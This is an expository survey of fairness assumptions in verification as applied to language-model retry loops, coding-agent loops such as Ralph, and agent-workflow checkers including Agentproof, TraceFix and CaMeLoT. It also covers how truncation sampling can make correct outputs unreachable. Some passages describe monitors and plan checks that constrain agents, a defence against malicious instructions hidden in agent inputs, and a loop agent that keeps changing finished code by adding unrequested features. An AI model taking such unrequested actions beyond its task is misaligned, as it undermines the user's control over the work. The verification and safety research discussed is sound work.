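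Abdulla, Atig and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Fairness for Weak Memory Verification*, restate α-fairness in terms of automata. When any deterministic finite automaton reads along with the run, the combined run must take every transition out of every combined state that it visits infinitely often. A run that repeats a cycle of real choices fails this test, because an automaton can track the position in the cycle, which determines the next choice. An earlier version of their work on parallel programs dealt only with termination and repeated visits to a state, for which ordinary fairness was enough. They needed the stronger constraint to cover every property that a finite automaton can check. This constraint, together with a limit on how far the shared memory can lag behind, is equivalent to their probabilistic version.

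In *Fairness, Computable Fairness and Randomness*, Jaeger treats all such constraints as partial descriptions of random behaviour and proposes a very strong one, computable fairness, that runs of a probabilistic system still satisfy with probability one. Jaeger's later *On fairness and randomness* (2009) relates fair behaviour to Martin-Löf's definition of randomness, under which a sequence is random if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. Jaeger also treats the probabilistic system there as an implementation of the nondeterministic one and studies which probabilities guarantee fairness with probability one. Earlier work had required each outcome's probability to stay above a fixed positive minimum, which for the retry loop means a positive lower bound on p. Jaeger replaces this with a more general condition, called divergence, that characterises the guaranteed fairness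 properties exactly.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Van Glabbeek and Höfner give every arrow in a diagram a probability above zero, with the probabilities of the arrows out of each state adding up to 1. A property holds under "probabilistic fairness" if it has probability one for every such assignment. They prove that exactly the same properties hold under strong fairness of transitions, which treats each arrow as a separate event.

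The theorem allows infinitely many states but only countably many arrows out of each, since uncountably many could not all have a probability above zero. It covers only properties of the form "the run reaches one of these good states". It does not extend to two passes in a row, which has probability one in the three-state diagram under every assignment but fails on some fair run. It also assumes that every choice is random, including a user's choice of prompt, and that an arrow's probability stays the same from one visit to the next.

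Fairness must apply to each transition separately. In one of their examples, two processes go round the same cycle of three steps, starting at different points, and the goal is for both to be at the same point. If they take turns, each process performs every step infinitely often, yet they never meet. Fairness about steps allows this run, but fairness about transitions excludes it, because a step that would bring them together is available infinitely often from the same joint state and the run never takes it.

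Under either notion, a property of this form holds exactly when a good state is reachable from every reachable state and every infinite run that avoids the good states visits some state infinitely often. The second condition is always true in a finite diagram, which leaves only the first, Katoen's criterion for reaching a goal almost surely. Extreme fairness and probabilistic fairness therefore agree on finite-state programs for properties of this form, as Pnueli had claimed.

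The second condition can fail for an agent whose notes grow after every failure. If it fails forever, it never returns to an earlier state, so each attempt has its own arrow to success and can have its own probability. If these are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the agent fails forever with probability

(3/4) × (7/8) × (15/16) × … ≈ 0.58

The run of endless failures is also strongly fair, because no arrow is available more than once. Neither notion of fairness guarantees success, even though success is possible at every attempt.

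Knowing the probabilities can let us prove more than strong fairness does in such cases. A random walk that goes up or down with equal probability almost surely reaches 0, but strong fairness cannot establish this, because a walk that goes up forever never visits a state twice and so satisfies strong fairness. If every attempt by the agent with growing notes passes with a probability of at least 0.001, whatever the notes contain, the agent almost surely succeeds. The proof needs the 0.001 minimum, because an endless run of failures still satisfies strong fairness.

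## The case for relying on repeated sampling

A minimum success probability, such as 0.001, is easiest to defend when every attempt starts from the same state, because the probability is then the same each time. Planning researchers have relied on retries since the 1990s, usually without knowing any of the probabilities.

### Plans that retry until they succeed

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan for actions with uncertain results. A weak plan can reach the goal, and a strong plan reaches it whatever happens. A strong-cyclic plan may repeat steps, but it can always still reach the goal and stops only when it has. Daniele, Traverso and Vardi (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, had already defined such plans formally, because many realistic tasks require trial and error.

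Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *Principles of AI Planning*, give the example of hitting a coconut until it breaks. Any hit may fail, so no fixed number of hits is certain to break it, and no strong plan exists. "Keep hitting it" is a strong-cyclic plan. They also describe building a house of cards, which may collapse at any step and set the builder back. The retry loop for the patch is like the coconut example, since a failed attempt leaves everything as it was.

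D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018), in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, call strong-cyclic plans the de facto standard solution in this field. By their definition, the plan must provide an action in every non-goal state it can reach, and the goal must be reachable from all of those states. This is Katoen's criterion for reaching a goal almost surely in a finite chain. The basic algorithm for finding such a plan in Nebel and Mattmüller's lecture starts with every state as a candidate. It repeatedly removes the states from which no plan can reach the goal without possibly leaving the candidate set. If the starting state remains, a strong-cyclic plan exists.

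Such a plan is useful only if the failures eventually end. Aminof and colleagues describe the intuition as expecting only a finite amount of bad luck. D'Ippolito and colleagues point out that earlier work had mostly left this assumption informal, and that a naive way of writing it down is too weak. Suppose we require only that an action repeated forever produces each of its effects infinitely often. An agent alternating between two files could then pass every time on the first and fail every time on the second. The action "run the model" would produce both effects infinitely often, but the second file would never get a correct patch. State-action fairness rules this out by applying the requirement to each state separately, so success on one task is no evidence that the model can ever succeed on another.

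### Identical draws by design

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before each draw. If the model, prompt and sampling settings stay the same, and every attempt starts with an empty context and the original files, the distribution of outputs is the same each time. The attempts are also independent as long as the sampling program uses new random numbers. (A program that restarts from the same random seed may repeat the same failure forever.) If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows if p is above zero, so a loop that retries without limit almost surely succeeds.

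This design answers both of van Glabbeek's replies to the argument from probability. The chance of success cannot shrink, because nothing that affects it changes between attempts. A developer can confirm that success is possible by observing a single correct output.

The length limit leaves only finitely many possible outputs. Those with probability zero have a total probability of zero, so any text the program has produced must have a probability above zero. If that text is correct, p is above zero too, whether the program succeeded once in two attempts or once in 10,000.

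A single success shows little about the size of p, the chance that any one attempt passes. If the first pass comes at attempt 50, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that p is at least about 0.001, because with a smaller p the chance of any pass within 50 attempts would be below 5 percent. This conclusion applies only to the setup that produced the success, so a new model version or a stricter sampling rule requires new evidence. It also assumes that the checker was right to accept the output.

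A passing attempt proves that the model can complete a task. If the task has to succeed only once, this proof comes too late to help decide whether to retry, because the loop stops at the first success. The proof is more useful for a task that recurs in the same form, such as rebuilding a file from an unchanged specification every night. A developer can test such a task in advance and rely on retries only if at least one attempt has passed.

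A program can sometimes prove that p is above zero without waiting for a success. *BEAVER* (2025) describes one that starts from an empty reply. At each step, it runs the model on the most probable unfinished text, extends that text with every possible next token, and records the probability of each result. A check accepts or rejects each completed text. The probabilities of the accepted texts add up to a lower bound on p, so one accepted text proves that p is above zero. *BEAVER* also proves that, for a given number of model runs, no other order leaves the most probable unfinished text with a lower probability. Long answers are still difficult. If each of the 200 tokens in a patch has probability 0.9, the whole patch has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, and the program may have to extend a vast number of likelier texts first.

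### The 4/δ model

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, apply the theory of Markov chains to systems in which a language model writes software and other tools try to prove it correct. They divide the work into four stages:

1. The language model writes code or a specification.
2. A compiler checks it for errors.
3. The system looks for loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program goes round a loop. Proofs about loops need them.
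4. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers and data, tries to complete the proof.

Each try at a stage succeeds with probability δ. If the try succeeds, the system moves to the next stage, and otherwise it repeats the stage. After the fourth stage it enters the state "Verified" and stays there. This makes the system an absorbing Markov chain, meaning that from every state the chain can reach a state it never leaves. By Katoen's criterion, the system almost surely reaches "Verified" whenever δ is above zero.

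To find the average number of tries, write m for the expected number at one stage. The first try always takes place, and with probability 1 − δ it fails and the stage starts over, so

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m

and therefore m = 1/δ. The expected numbers for the four stages add up to 4/δ, which is 8 tries for δ = 0.5 and 40 for δ = 0.1.

The paper's main theorem gives this result, but an earlier passage gives the mean as (4 − 3δ)/δ, which does not fit the chain. If δ = 1, every try succeeds and the chain takes four steps, but this formula gives one. The formula would be right if the count included all the failures but only one of the four successes.

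If every stage has the same success probability δ, 4/δ is the average number of tries rather than a limit, despite the paper's title. With δ = 0.1, the average is 40 tries, and 42 percent of runs need more. If the stages differ and δ is the lowest of their success probabilities, 4/δ is an upper bound on the average.

Dantas and colleagues also state that the probability of needing more than k tries is at most a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. This is true for one stage but not for four. A run is unfinished after k tries if it has had three or fewer successes, and the number of ways to place three successes among k tries grows roughly as k³, so no constant is large enough for every k. For δ = 0.1 and k = 97, their formula gives at most 0.15 percent, but the correct figure is 1 percent, which matches the 99th percentile of 97 tries in their simulation. The probability still falls exponentially, but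 a little more slowly than they state.

The model requires that the chance of success depend only on the current stage (the memoryless assumption), stay constant over time (the stationary assumption), and be the same at all four stages. The system must also never have to return to an earlier stage.

A fresh context and a fixed prompt can make repeated tries at one stage memoryless and stationary, but the stages also pass work on to each other. Suppose the code from the first stage compiles but contains a bug that makes the specification false. No valid proof exists, so the fourth stage fails every time, and the chain has no arrow back to the first. A practical system would go back and write new code. It would still almost surely succeed if "Verified" stayed reachable from every state, but the average could be much higher. If every failure sent the system back to the first stage, the average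 would be

1/δ + 1/δ² + 1/δ³ + 1/δ⁴

which is 30 tries for δ = 0.5, instead of 8. Dantas and colleagues leave dependence between the stages to future work.

One argument for the memoryless assumption is that generating text within a limited context window (the text the model can take into account) is a Markov process. However, the state of that process is all the text in the window. Reducing it to the name of the current stage assumes that nothing else in the text affects the chance of success.

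The paper reports 90,000 trials, all of which reached verification, but none involved a language model. A program ran 10,000 trials for each of nine values of δ, from 0.1 to 0.9. In each trial, it randomly drew the number of tries at each of four stages from the distribution that the theory predicts, then added the four numbers. The average total for δ = 0.1 was 39.876, compared with a predicted 40. This confirms the formula for the mean, but it cannot test the assumptions about δ, because they are built into the program. The paper leaves experiments with real models to future work.

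Its typical values of δ come from published benchmarks and range from 0.36, for a model that writes loop invariants, to 0.88, for a system that writes specifications. Such benchmarks usually measure the share of tasks that a system solves, not its chance of solving a particular task. A model could score 0.5 by solving every task half the time, in which case retrying helps with all of them, or by always solving half the tasks and never solving the rest, in which case retrying is useless.

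Dantas and colleagues accept that δ may fall during a long run, for instance as the context fills up. They suggest monitoring the recent success rate and, if it drops below 0.3, resetting the context or raising the temperature. Some programmers already use a loop that resets the context on every iteration.

### The Ralph loop

*Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (Huntley, 2025) describes Ralph, a technique that in its simplest form is a one-line command that sends the same prompt to a coding agent over and over. The agent starts each round with a new context window and is instructed to choose the most important task and run the relevant tests afterwards. Huntley recommends only one task per round. Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED, and writes that the technique takes faith and "a belief in eventual consistency", an informal fairness assumption, because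 more rounds can resolve most problems.

*A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) reports that CURSED came out in September 2025 with a standard library and a compiler written in CURSED itself. Such a loop can therefore complete a large project. But Huntley watched the agent and changed the prompt when the agent went wrong, so the project does not show that a fixed prompt would have been enough.

Each round clears only the context. The source code, the specifications, a to-do list, a file of notes on how to build the program and the Git history, which stores earlier versions of files, all persist. The prompt includes an instruction to explain in writing why each test matters, because later rounds will not have the agent's reasoning in their context. Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* describes the technique as feeding the AI's output back into itself, errors included, but in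 Huntley's version this happens only through the files.

The agent reads files that earlier rounds have changed, so the rounds are not identical draws. As with the agent whose notes keep growing, the loop would still almost surely succeed eventually if its chance of success in each round never fell below some fixed minimum above zero.

More iterations of Ralph, Huntley's coding-agent loop, can leave a project worse off. Huntley warns that users will sometimes wake up to code that no longer compiles and that the loop cannot repair. A person then has to decide whether to write new prompts or restore an earlier version from Git. Once, the compiler's error messages filled the agent's whole context window. Huntley recommends the technique only for new projects and expects it to get them about 90 percent done.

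The one-line command also has no stopping condition, so the loop keeps changing the program after it is finished. Dex reports that Huntley calls the result "overbaking", in which, after too many rounds, the agent adds strange features such as encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Katoen's criterion assumes that a run stays at the goal once it reaches it, so the loop needs a stopping condition.

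Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for the company's coding agent Claude Code, sends the agent the same prompt again whenever it tries to end its session. The loop ends when the agent outputs a phrase that the user has chosen, such as "DONE", or after a maximum number of rounds. Dex dates the plugin to December 2025, and Anthropic's page lists 196,527 installations.

According to the plugin's command file, which remorses (2026) copied in *Claude Code ralph-loop markdown from anthropics/claude-code via opensrc*, the loop starts in the current session, so earlier rounds can remain in the context. Dex objects that the plugin misses the main point of Ralph, which is to divide the work among independent context windows. Huntley also does not accept the plugin as the real technique.

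| Loop | Context | Files and version history | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop for the patch | New for each attempt | Restored for each attempt | The test passes |
| Huntley's loop | New for each round | Kept | A person stops it |
| Anthropic's plugin | Same session continues | Kept | A chosen phrase or a limit on rounds |

Either version of Ralph can still provide identical draws if an attempt means a whole run of the loop instead of a single round. Dex once let a loop reorganise a company's web code for six hours, but the result soon conflicted with other people's changes. Dex concluded that rerunning the loop on the new code with the same prompt was easier than merging the two versions. If such runs start from the same files and have the same limit on rounds, they are independent and equally likely to succeed, even if the rounds within a run affect each other. One run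 that ends with a correct program then proves that the probability of success is above zero, although each further attempt may take another six hours.

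## The case against assuming fairness

A developer who uses the same prompt and restores the files before every attempt knows why the odds of success stay the same. Anyone can assume fairness without knowing this, for any diagram in which success stays possible. Van Glabbeek argues against assuming fairness by default, because many systems that fit such a diagram may never succeed.

### Bob phones Alice

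In an example from van Glabbeek and Höfner, Bob phones Alice repeatedly, and each time she either answers or does something else, such as eating an apple. Their model has two states, one in which Bob is still trying and one in which they are talking. Alice's other activities lead back to the first state. Every notion of fairness in their survey, weak or strong, implies that Bob eventually gets through, because Alice could always answer. But Alice may not want to talk to Bob, perhaps because she has broken up with him, in which case he won't get through however often he calls.

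The retry loop for the patch has the same two-state diagram, with a passing attempt in place of Alice's answer. Without probabilities, the diagram is the same whether the model passes on 2 percent of attempts or never.

Van Glabbeek adds the case of Bart, who waits at a crowded bar with no queue. The staff could serve Bart at any moment, but they may serve other people forever. A queue would justify assuming that everyone who waits is eventually served, as it does for a semaphore.

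A third example comes from wireless networks, where links can appear and disappear at any time, so it always remains possible for a data packet to reach its destination. Full fairness, the strongest possible fairness assumption, treats a goal as certain if it is reachable from every state that a run can reach. It therefore implies that the packet arrives, even without assuming that a working route exists and lasts long enough. Van Glabbeek thinks this result has little to do with real networks. He regards all three examples as typical and the alternating bit protocol as the exception.

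### The exchange with the referee

Van Glabbeek replies to the probabilistic defence of fairness that the chance of success may shrink too fast to guarantee eventual success, and that an outcome in the model may be impossible in reality. A referee of his paper disagreed, and the paper describes their discussion of a buffer that repeatedly reads a bit and passes it on. Full fairness implies that the buffer eventually passes on a 1. Van Glabbeek considers this conclusion unwarranted because whoever supplies the bits may only ever send 0s.

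The referee answered that, according to the diagram, a 1 is possible in every round, and that allowing for a supplier that never sends a 1 requires a different diagram, with an extra state from which only 0s can arrive. Even full fairness would not imply that a 1 ever arrives in that diagram. But van Glabbeek thinks the new diagram describes the buffer badly, because the buffer would accept a 1 at any time. In his view, the model of a device should not depend on where the device will be used.

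The second case was a device that chooses for itself whether to send a 0 or a 1. Van Glabbeek argued that the chance of a 1 might shrink after each round. The referee replied that such a device would enter a new state, with new odds, after every choice, so a finite diagram would not describe it correctly.

The referee is right about Markov chains. A run in a finite diagram with fixed probabilities almost surely reaches a goal that stays reachable, as van Glabbeek and Höfner's theorem on probabilistic fairness implies.

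Van Glabbeek answers that a nondeterministic choice represents a decision by some part of the environment that the modeller has left out or does not understand, not a draw with fixed odds. That part might choose 0 every time, or an unknown adversary might roll "an increasingly unfair dice". Computer scientists call this reading demonic choice. A proof based on it has to hold in the most hostile environment, just as a guarantee for a Markov decision process has to hold for every scheduler.

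The two sides disagree mainly about what a state includes. The probabilistic defence works if the state records everything that affects the odds of the next choice. If something outside the model affects those odds, the defence can't rely on them being fixed.

### Progress and justness

Van Glabbeek does always assume progress, meaning that a system eventually takes a step if it can do so without outside help. Without this assumption, a program could stop at any moment for no reason, and no interesting liveness property would hold. If a model contains only Cataline in Paris with a croissant, progress implies that she eats it. Progress does not cover steps that need the environment to cooperate, so the buffer may wait forever for a bit.

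If the system also includes Alice, who makes endless phone calls in London, her calls alone count as progress, even if Cataline never eats. But nothing prevents Cataline from eating, so van Glabbeek proposes a stronger assumption called justness. Under justness, if a group of components can take a step without outside help, at least one of them must eventually take part in some step. Eating the croissant involves only Cataline and is the only step she can take, so justness implies that she eats it.

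Two small programs show how justness differs from fairness. In both, x and y start at 0.

- P runs two independent processes. One sets x to 1, and the other keeps adding 1 to y forever.
- Q is a single loop. In each round it either adds 1 to y or, if x is still 0, sets x to 1. Nothing specifies how it chooses.

P and Q have the same diagram, but the assumptions guarantee different things about them:

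| Assumption | y reaches 7 in P and Q | x reaches 1 in P | x reaches 1 in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Progress | Yes | No | No |
| Justness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Q may add to y in every round. Justness allows this because the loop takes part in every step. The retry loop for the patch resembles Q, since a single process either passes or fails in each round. If the model and the test need no outside help, justness implies that the loop keeps trying, but not that any attempt passes.

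Justness is more useful when several agents work independently, because it implies that none of them waits forever just because the others are busy. It does not imply this if the agents compete for a lock, as van Glabbeek and Höfner show with two processes that share a semaphore.

*Justness* (van Glabbeek, 2019) recommends assuming justness for typical applications, because progress is too weak for many liveness properties and fairness is often too strong. Justness is not enough for the alternating bit protocol. In such cases, van Glabbeek accepts a local fairness assumption, which covers one choice in one system and needs its own justification. He objects to global fairness assumptions, which cover every choice of a certain kind.

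### What a developer knows about the draws

A language model's draw is a good candidate for a local assumption. Demonic choice suits decisions whose cause nobody knows, but the sampling software defines how a model picks its tokens. If every attempt starts fresh with the same prompt, the state also includes everything that affects the odds, as the referee's argument requires. Treating the draw as demonic would mean planning for a random number generator that keeps producing failures forever. The assumption still requires p to be above zero.

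That condition brings back part of van Glabbeek's objection. The developer may have drawn the arrow from "trying" to "passed" only in the hope that the model can write a correct patch.

A retry's outcome also depends on the prompt, parts of which come from outside the model. Suppose the agent must download a library before it can test the patch, and the server hosting the library has shut down for good. Every attempt fails, even though the model's draws are as random as before. A diagram that allows the server to answer or not answer each request still has a path to "passed", but assuming fairness here would be the same mistake as assuming that the packet arrives in a network with no working route. Users, web pages and other agents also contribute to prompts, and like the supplier of bits, they may never send the right input.

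### Checking agents without assumptions about sampling

Some recent tools treat even the model's own choices as demonic. *Containment Verification* describes the purest version, in which the model may choose any action of the permitted types and the surrounding software must enforce the rules regardless.

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to groups of agents that work together. A language model writes a protocol for the group, TLC searches it for errors, and the model fixes the errors TLC finds. If an agent may either approve a draft or ask for changes, TLC explores both options, even if the agent would almost always choose the same one.

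The protocols include a weak fairness declaration, but it has no effect because Xia and colleagues check only safety properties. They leave out liveness because "a reviewer may reject indefinitely", which they regard as legitimate. The reviewer is free to keep rejecting, just as Alice is free never to answer, so requiring every protocol to finish would reject correct ones.

The proofs therefore cannot show whether the work gets done, so Xia and colleagues measured this separately. They simulated 432 runs with gpt-5-mini, using verified protocols and a monitor that blocked messages outside the agreed channels. The agents met all their objectives in 81.5 percent of runs. In 8.8 percent, they got stuck waiting for each other or kept acting without making progress, because they had departed from the verified order of steps.

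People proving liveness in TLA+, the language that TLC checks, still normally assume weak or strong fairness. *TLA-Verus* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is to exclude runs where nothing happens or only irrelevant events repeat.

### Agentproof and the reachable exit

Many agent frameworks represent a workflow as a graph in which each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call, a human approval or a router that chooses the next step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from four frameworks and checks every path, whatever the model might decide at a router. If no path violates a rule such as "never delete a database table", the rule holds for every possible model output, provided the graph matches the program. The check can raise false alarms about paths the model would never take.

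One of Agentproof's checks resembles a proof that the workflow finishes. It searches backward from the exits and reports every reachable node with no path to an exit. Among the 18 test workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote, it found one in which brainstorming agents take turns forever. Neither fairness nor random sampling could make that workflow finish, because it has no path from those agents to an exit.

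However, the check accepts a workflow in which a writer and a reviewer can send a draft back and forth without limit, as long as the reviewer can approve it. Agentproof counts only finite runs as complete, so the endless exchange is not a violation.

The check tests exactly the condition under which full fairness would guarantee an exit. If every router took each of its arrows with a fixed probability above zero, Katoen's criterion would also show that the workflow almost surely finishes. Without any assumption about sampling, the check shows only that every node the workflow can reach has a path to an exit. A developer drew the arrow for approval, but the model may never choose it. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) draws a similar distinction for another language for agent workflows. In that language, every partial run can be extended to a complete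 one, but this does not guarantee that an individual call to a model ends.

Agentproof's rules for the order of events cover only safety properties, although one form looks like liveness. Agentproof reports a violation of the rule "draft_email -> F human_review", where F stands for "eventually", only if the agent drafts another email before a review. A run that drafts one email and never gets a review satisfies the rule, even though the rule seems to require a review after every draft. Another form sets a deadline by requiring the second event within a given number of steps, so it is also a safety property.

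### CaMeLoT and the fixed plan

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does check liveness, but only after a language model has written a fixed plan. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against malicious instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads. The model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which CaMeLoT converts into a finite diagram and checks before any tool runs. A second model may still produce random output while the plan runs, but that output only supplies values for the program's variables. If such a value decides between two branches, CaMeLoT checks both.

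Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on an agent that handles security alerts. They wrote seven rules and an unsafe plan for each. One rule requires the agent to later resolve any incident ticket it opens or pass it to the response team, whichever path the agent takes. Another requires the agent to isolate the affected computer at some point. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only one.

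The safe plan in this test has eight tool calls in a fixed order. If every tool responds and CaMeL allows each call, progress is enough to conclude that every call eventually happens. CaMeL may still block a call because of facts that emerge only while the plan runs. The conclusion also doesn't cover the results of the calls, because CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes. A call to isolate a computer satisfies the rule even if the computer stays connected.

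Loops cause more difficulty. CaMeLoT represents a loop as a free choice between another round and leaving, so its diagram contains a run that never leaves the loop. Without a fairness constraint, a plan with a loop fails the rule "the plan eventually finishes", even if the loop only goes through a list of five emails. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification may block safe plans. A local fairness assumption would be justified for the email loop because the list runs out, which has nothing to do with sampling.

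Some of CaMeLoT's rules require only that an action stay possible. In one example, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if any look suspicious. The resulting rule requires a path to changing the password to exist after the check. As with Agentproof's exit check, the agent can satisfy this rule without ever taking that path.

If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the violation to the model and asks for a new plan, up to a set number of times. This is a retry loop, and the verification does not show that the model will ever write an acceptable plan. An acceptable plan also may not do what the user wanted. In a comparison on 97 tasks, 22 failed under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT for this reason.

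### Assuming more about the model

Other tools do make assumptions about the model's behaviour. When *Lean4Agent* (2026) checks a workflow before use, it assumes that a model can achieve the stated result of each step whenever the step's preconditions hold. This is a stronger assumption than that retries eventually succeed, because the check makes no allowance for failed attempts. *AgentGuard* (2025) describes a tool that builds a Markov decision process from an agent's observed behaviour and keeps updating it as the agent works. The tool can then calculate quantities such as the probability of failure within given limits. These estimates are based on the prompts that the agent has met so far, so a hostile environment could still make them wrong.

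## Whether a correct output has probability above zero

A fairness assumption about a model's draws is wrong if the model can never produce a correct output. At any temperature above zero, the softmax gives every text within the length limit, including every correct patch, a positive probability, which suggests that the model can always produce a correct output. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Invisible Leash?* for a sampler that may use the whole vocabulary. They add that many correct texts are too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples.

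The argument also applies to a model that has learned nothing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a program picking tokens uniformly at random would also find the right answer, given an astronomically large number of tries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a program would have a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ probability of writing any given 200-token patch on each try. The argument also assumes that the sampling program uses the softmax probabilities unchanged, but many programs modify them first.

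### Rules that cut tokens

A truncation rule picks a set of allowed tokens at each step. As Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, it sets the probability of every other token to exactly zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, since it keeps only the most probable token. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, define four common rules that keep more:

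- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p starts with the most probable token and keeps adding the next until their total probability reaches a set value. (This value is also called p, but it has nothing to do with the success probability.)
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.
- Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

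Suppose a loop stops one item too early because a line uses `<` (less than) instead of `<=` (less than or equal to). The prompt contains the line and an instruction to output only the correct operator, so the only correct output is the single token `<=`. The model gives the highest probability to the operator already in the line, `<`. The table shows the four most probable tokens, and all other tokens together have probability 0.01.

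| Next token | Probability | Greedy | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, 0.95 | Min-p, 0.05 | Epsilon, 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` | 0.91 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| `!=` | 0.05 | cut | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| `>` | 0.02 | cut | kept | cut | cut | kept |
| `<=` | 0.01 | cut | cut | cut | cut | kept |

Without truncation, the success probability is 0.01 and the retry loop almost surely succeeds. Under the first four rules the probability is exactly zero, so retrying never helps, even though all of them except greedy decoding still sample at random. The outcome depends on the settings as much as on the rule. For example, top-k with k = 4 would keep the right operator, and epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.02 would remove it.

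Greedy decoding normally produces the same output every time, so a greedy loop that fails once keeps failing, even though the model may be able to solve the problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 29 school-level maths problems that it got wrong with greedy decoding. With random sampling, the model solved them in 23.5 percent of attempts on average, and it solved each one at least once within 64 attempts. The model got these problems right after further training, so they were probably easier for it than the others it had failed.

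Top-p can cut tokens that are not rare. Hewitt and colleagues found that the 2019 model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document starts with "Donald". Top-p at 0.95 then keeps only "Trump", so a story that opens with "Donald Duck" has probability zero.

Developers accept that truncation rules out some correct outputs because improbable tokens are often nonsense, and one of them can spoil the rest of the text. If nonsense tokens together have a probability of 1 percent at each step, a 200-token patch has only about a 13 percent chance of containing none. Truncation can therefore raise the success probability on most tasks while setting it to zero on a few. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) proves that if a model never underestimates a token's probability by more than a fixed factor, a high enough probability threshold removes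 every token that could not occur in real text. The paper adds that thresholds necessarily discard some tokens that could occur.

Li and colleagues treat the texts that survive truncation as the leaves of a tree that branches wherever the truncation rule keeps more than one token. Their program visits a different leaf each time instead of drawing leaves at random. If such a program visited every leaf and found no correct text, that would prove that the success probability is zero. Except for short answers, the tree is usually far too large to search completely.

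### Temperature, rounding and length

Temperature removes no tokens by itself, but it can make them very rare. If one token's score is lower than another's by a gap g, the softmax makes it less probable by a factor of

exp(−g / T)

For a gap of 10, this factor is about 1 in 150 at T = 2, 1 in 22,000 at T = 1 and 1 in 500 million at T = 0.5. Halving the temperature squares the factor. If a correct text needs several such tokens, their factors multiply.

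A low temperature also makes top-p and min-p stricter, because sampling programs usually apply the temperature first. At T = 0.6, the probability of `<` in the example rises from 0.91 to about 0.99. Top-p at 0.95 then keeps only that token, as greedy decoding would. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used this temperature and top-p. A developer may also truncate without knowing it, because software libraries can apply default limits on top of the chosen setting, as Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Truncation Blind Spot*.

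Rounding adds another cutoff. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the exponential rounds to zero once g / T exceeds about 104. For a gap of 10, this happens at temperatures below 0.096. In the 16-bit "half precision" format, the limit is only about 17, so a gap of 10 exceeds it at T = 0.5, where g / T is 20.

The random draw has limited precision too. Some programs divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens, draw a number from it and pick the token whose share contains that number. If the number has 24 random bits, it can take about 16.8 million values, and a token whose share lies between two neighbouring values is never picked. The softmax argument holds for exact real numbers, but it fails for such tokens. This rarely matters in practice, because few people would retry long enough to see one.

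The limit on output length is a more practical obstacle. If no correct patch fits within it, every attempt fails, as with the prompt that left room for only ten tokens. A limit can also reduce the probability of success without making it zero. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a small model could write up to 8,192 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and it gave no final answer in 12.2 percent of its responses. A correct response could still fit, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

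### Words that people use and truncation removes

Garcés Arias and colleagues measured how often truncation would exclude the next token in human-written text. They used 5,261 passages from fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports, and five open models, the largest with 11 billion parameters. At each position, they computed the model's probabilities from the preceding text and checked whether the truncation rule would have kept the writer's token.

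| Rule | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 3.9% |

Most human tokens would not be excluded, since the median one was the model's first or second choice. But a few ranked so low that the mean rank was between 50 and 155. In a separate test with three versions of GPT-2, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42 percent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12 percent of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

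Rules with a probability threshold excluded fewer of the tokens that humans wrote. Epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.0003 excluded 4.2 percent of them, compared with 8.8 percent for top-p at 0.9 in the same analysis. A threshold lets in more tokens when the model spreads its probability over many plausible words, whereas top-p stops adding tokens once their combined probability reaches a set total.

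These figures do not give a rate of unreachable answers. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that the rate per token does not determine how many whole passages survive. Exclusions are not independent, since a passage full of unusual names may lose many tokens while a plain one loses none. If a rule did exclude each token independently with probability 8 percent, only about one 200-token text in 17 million would survive.

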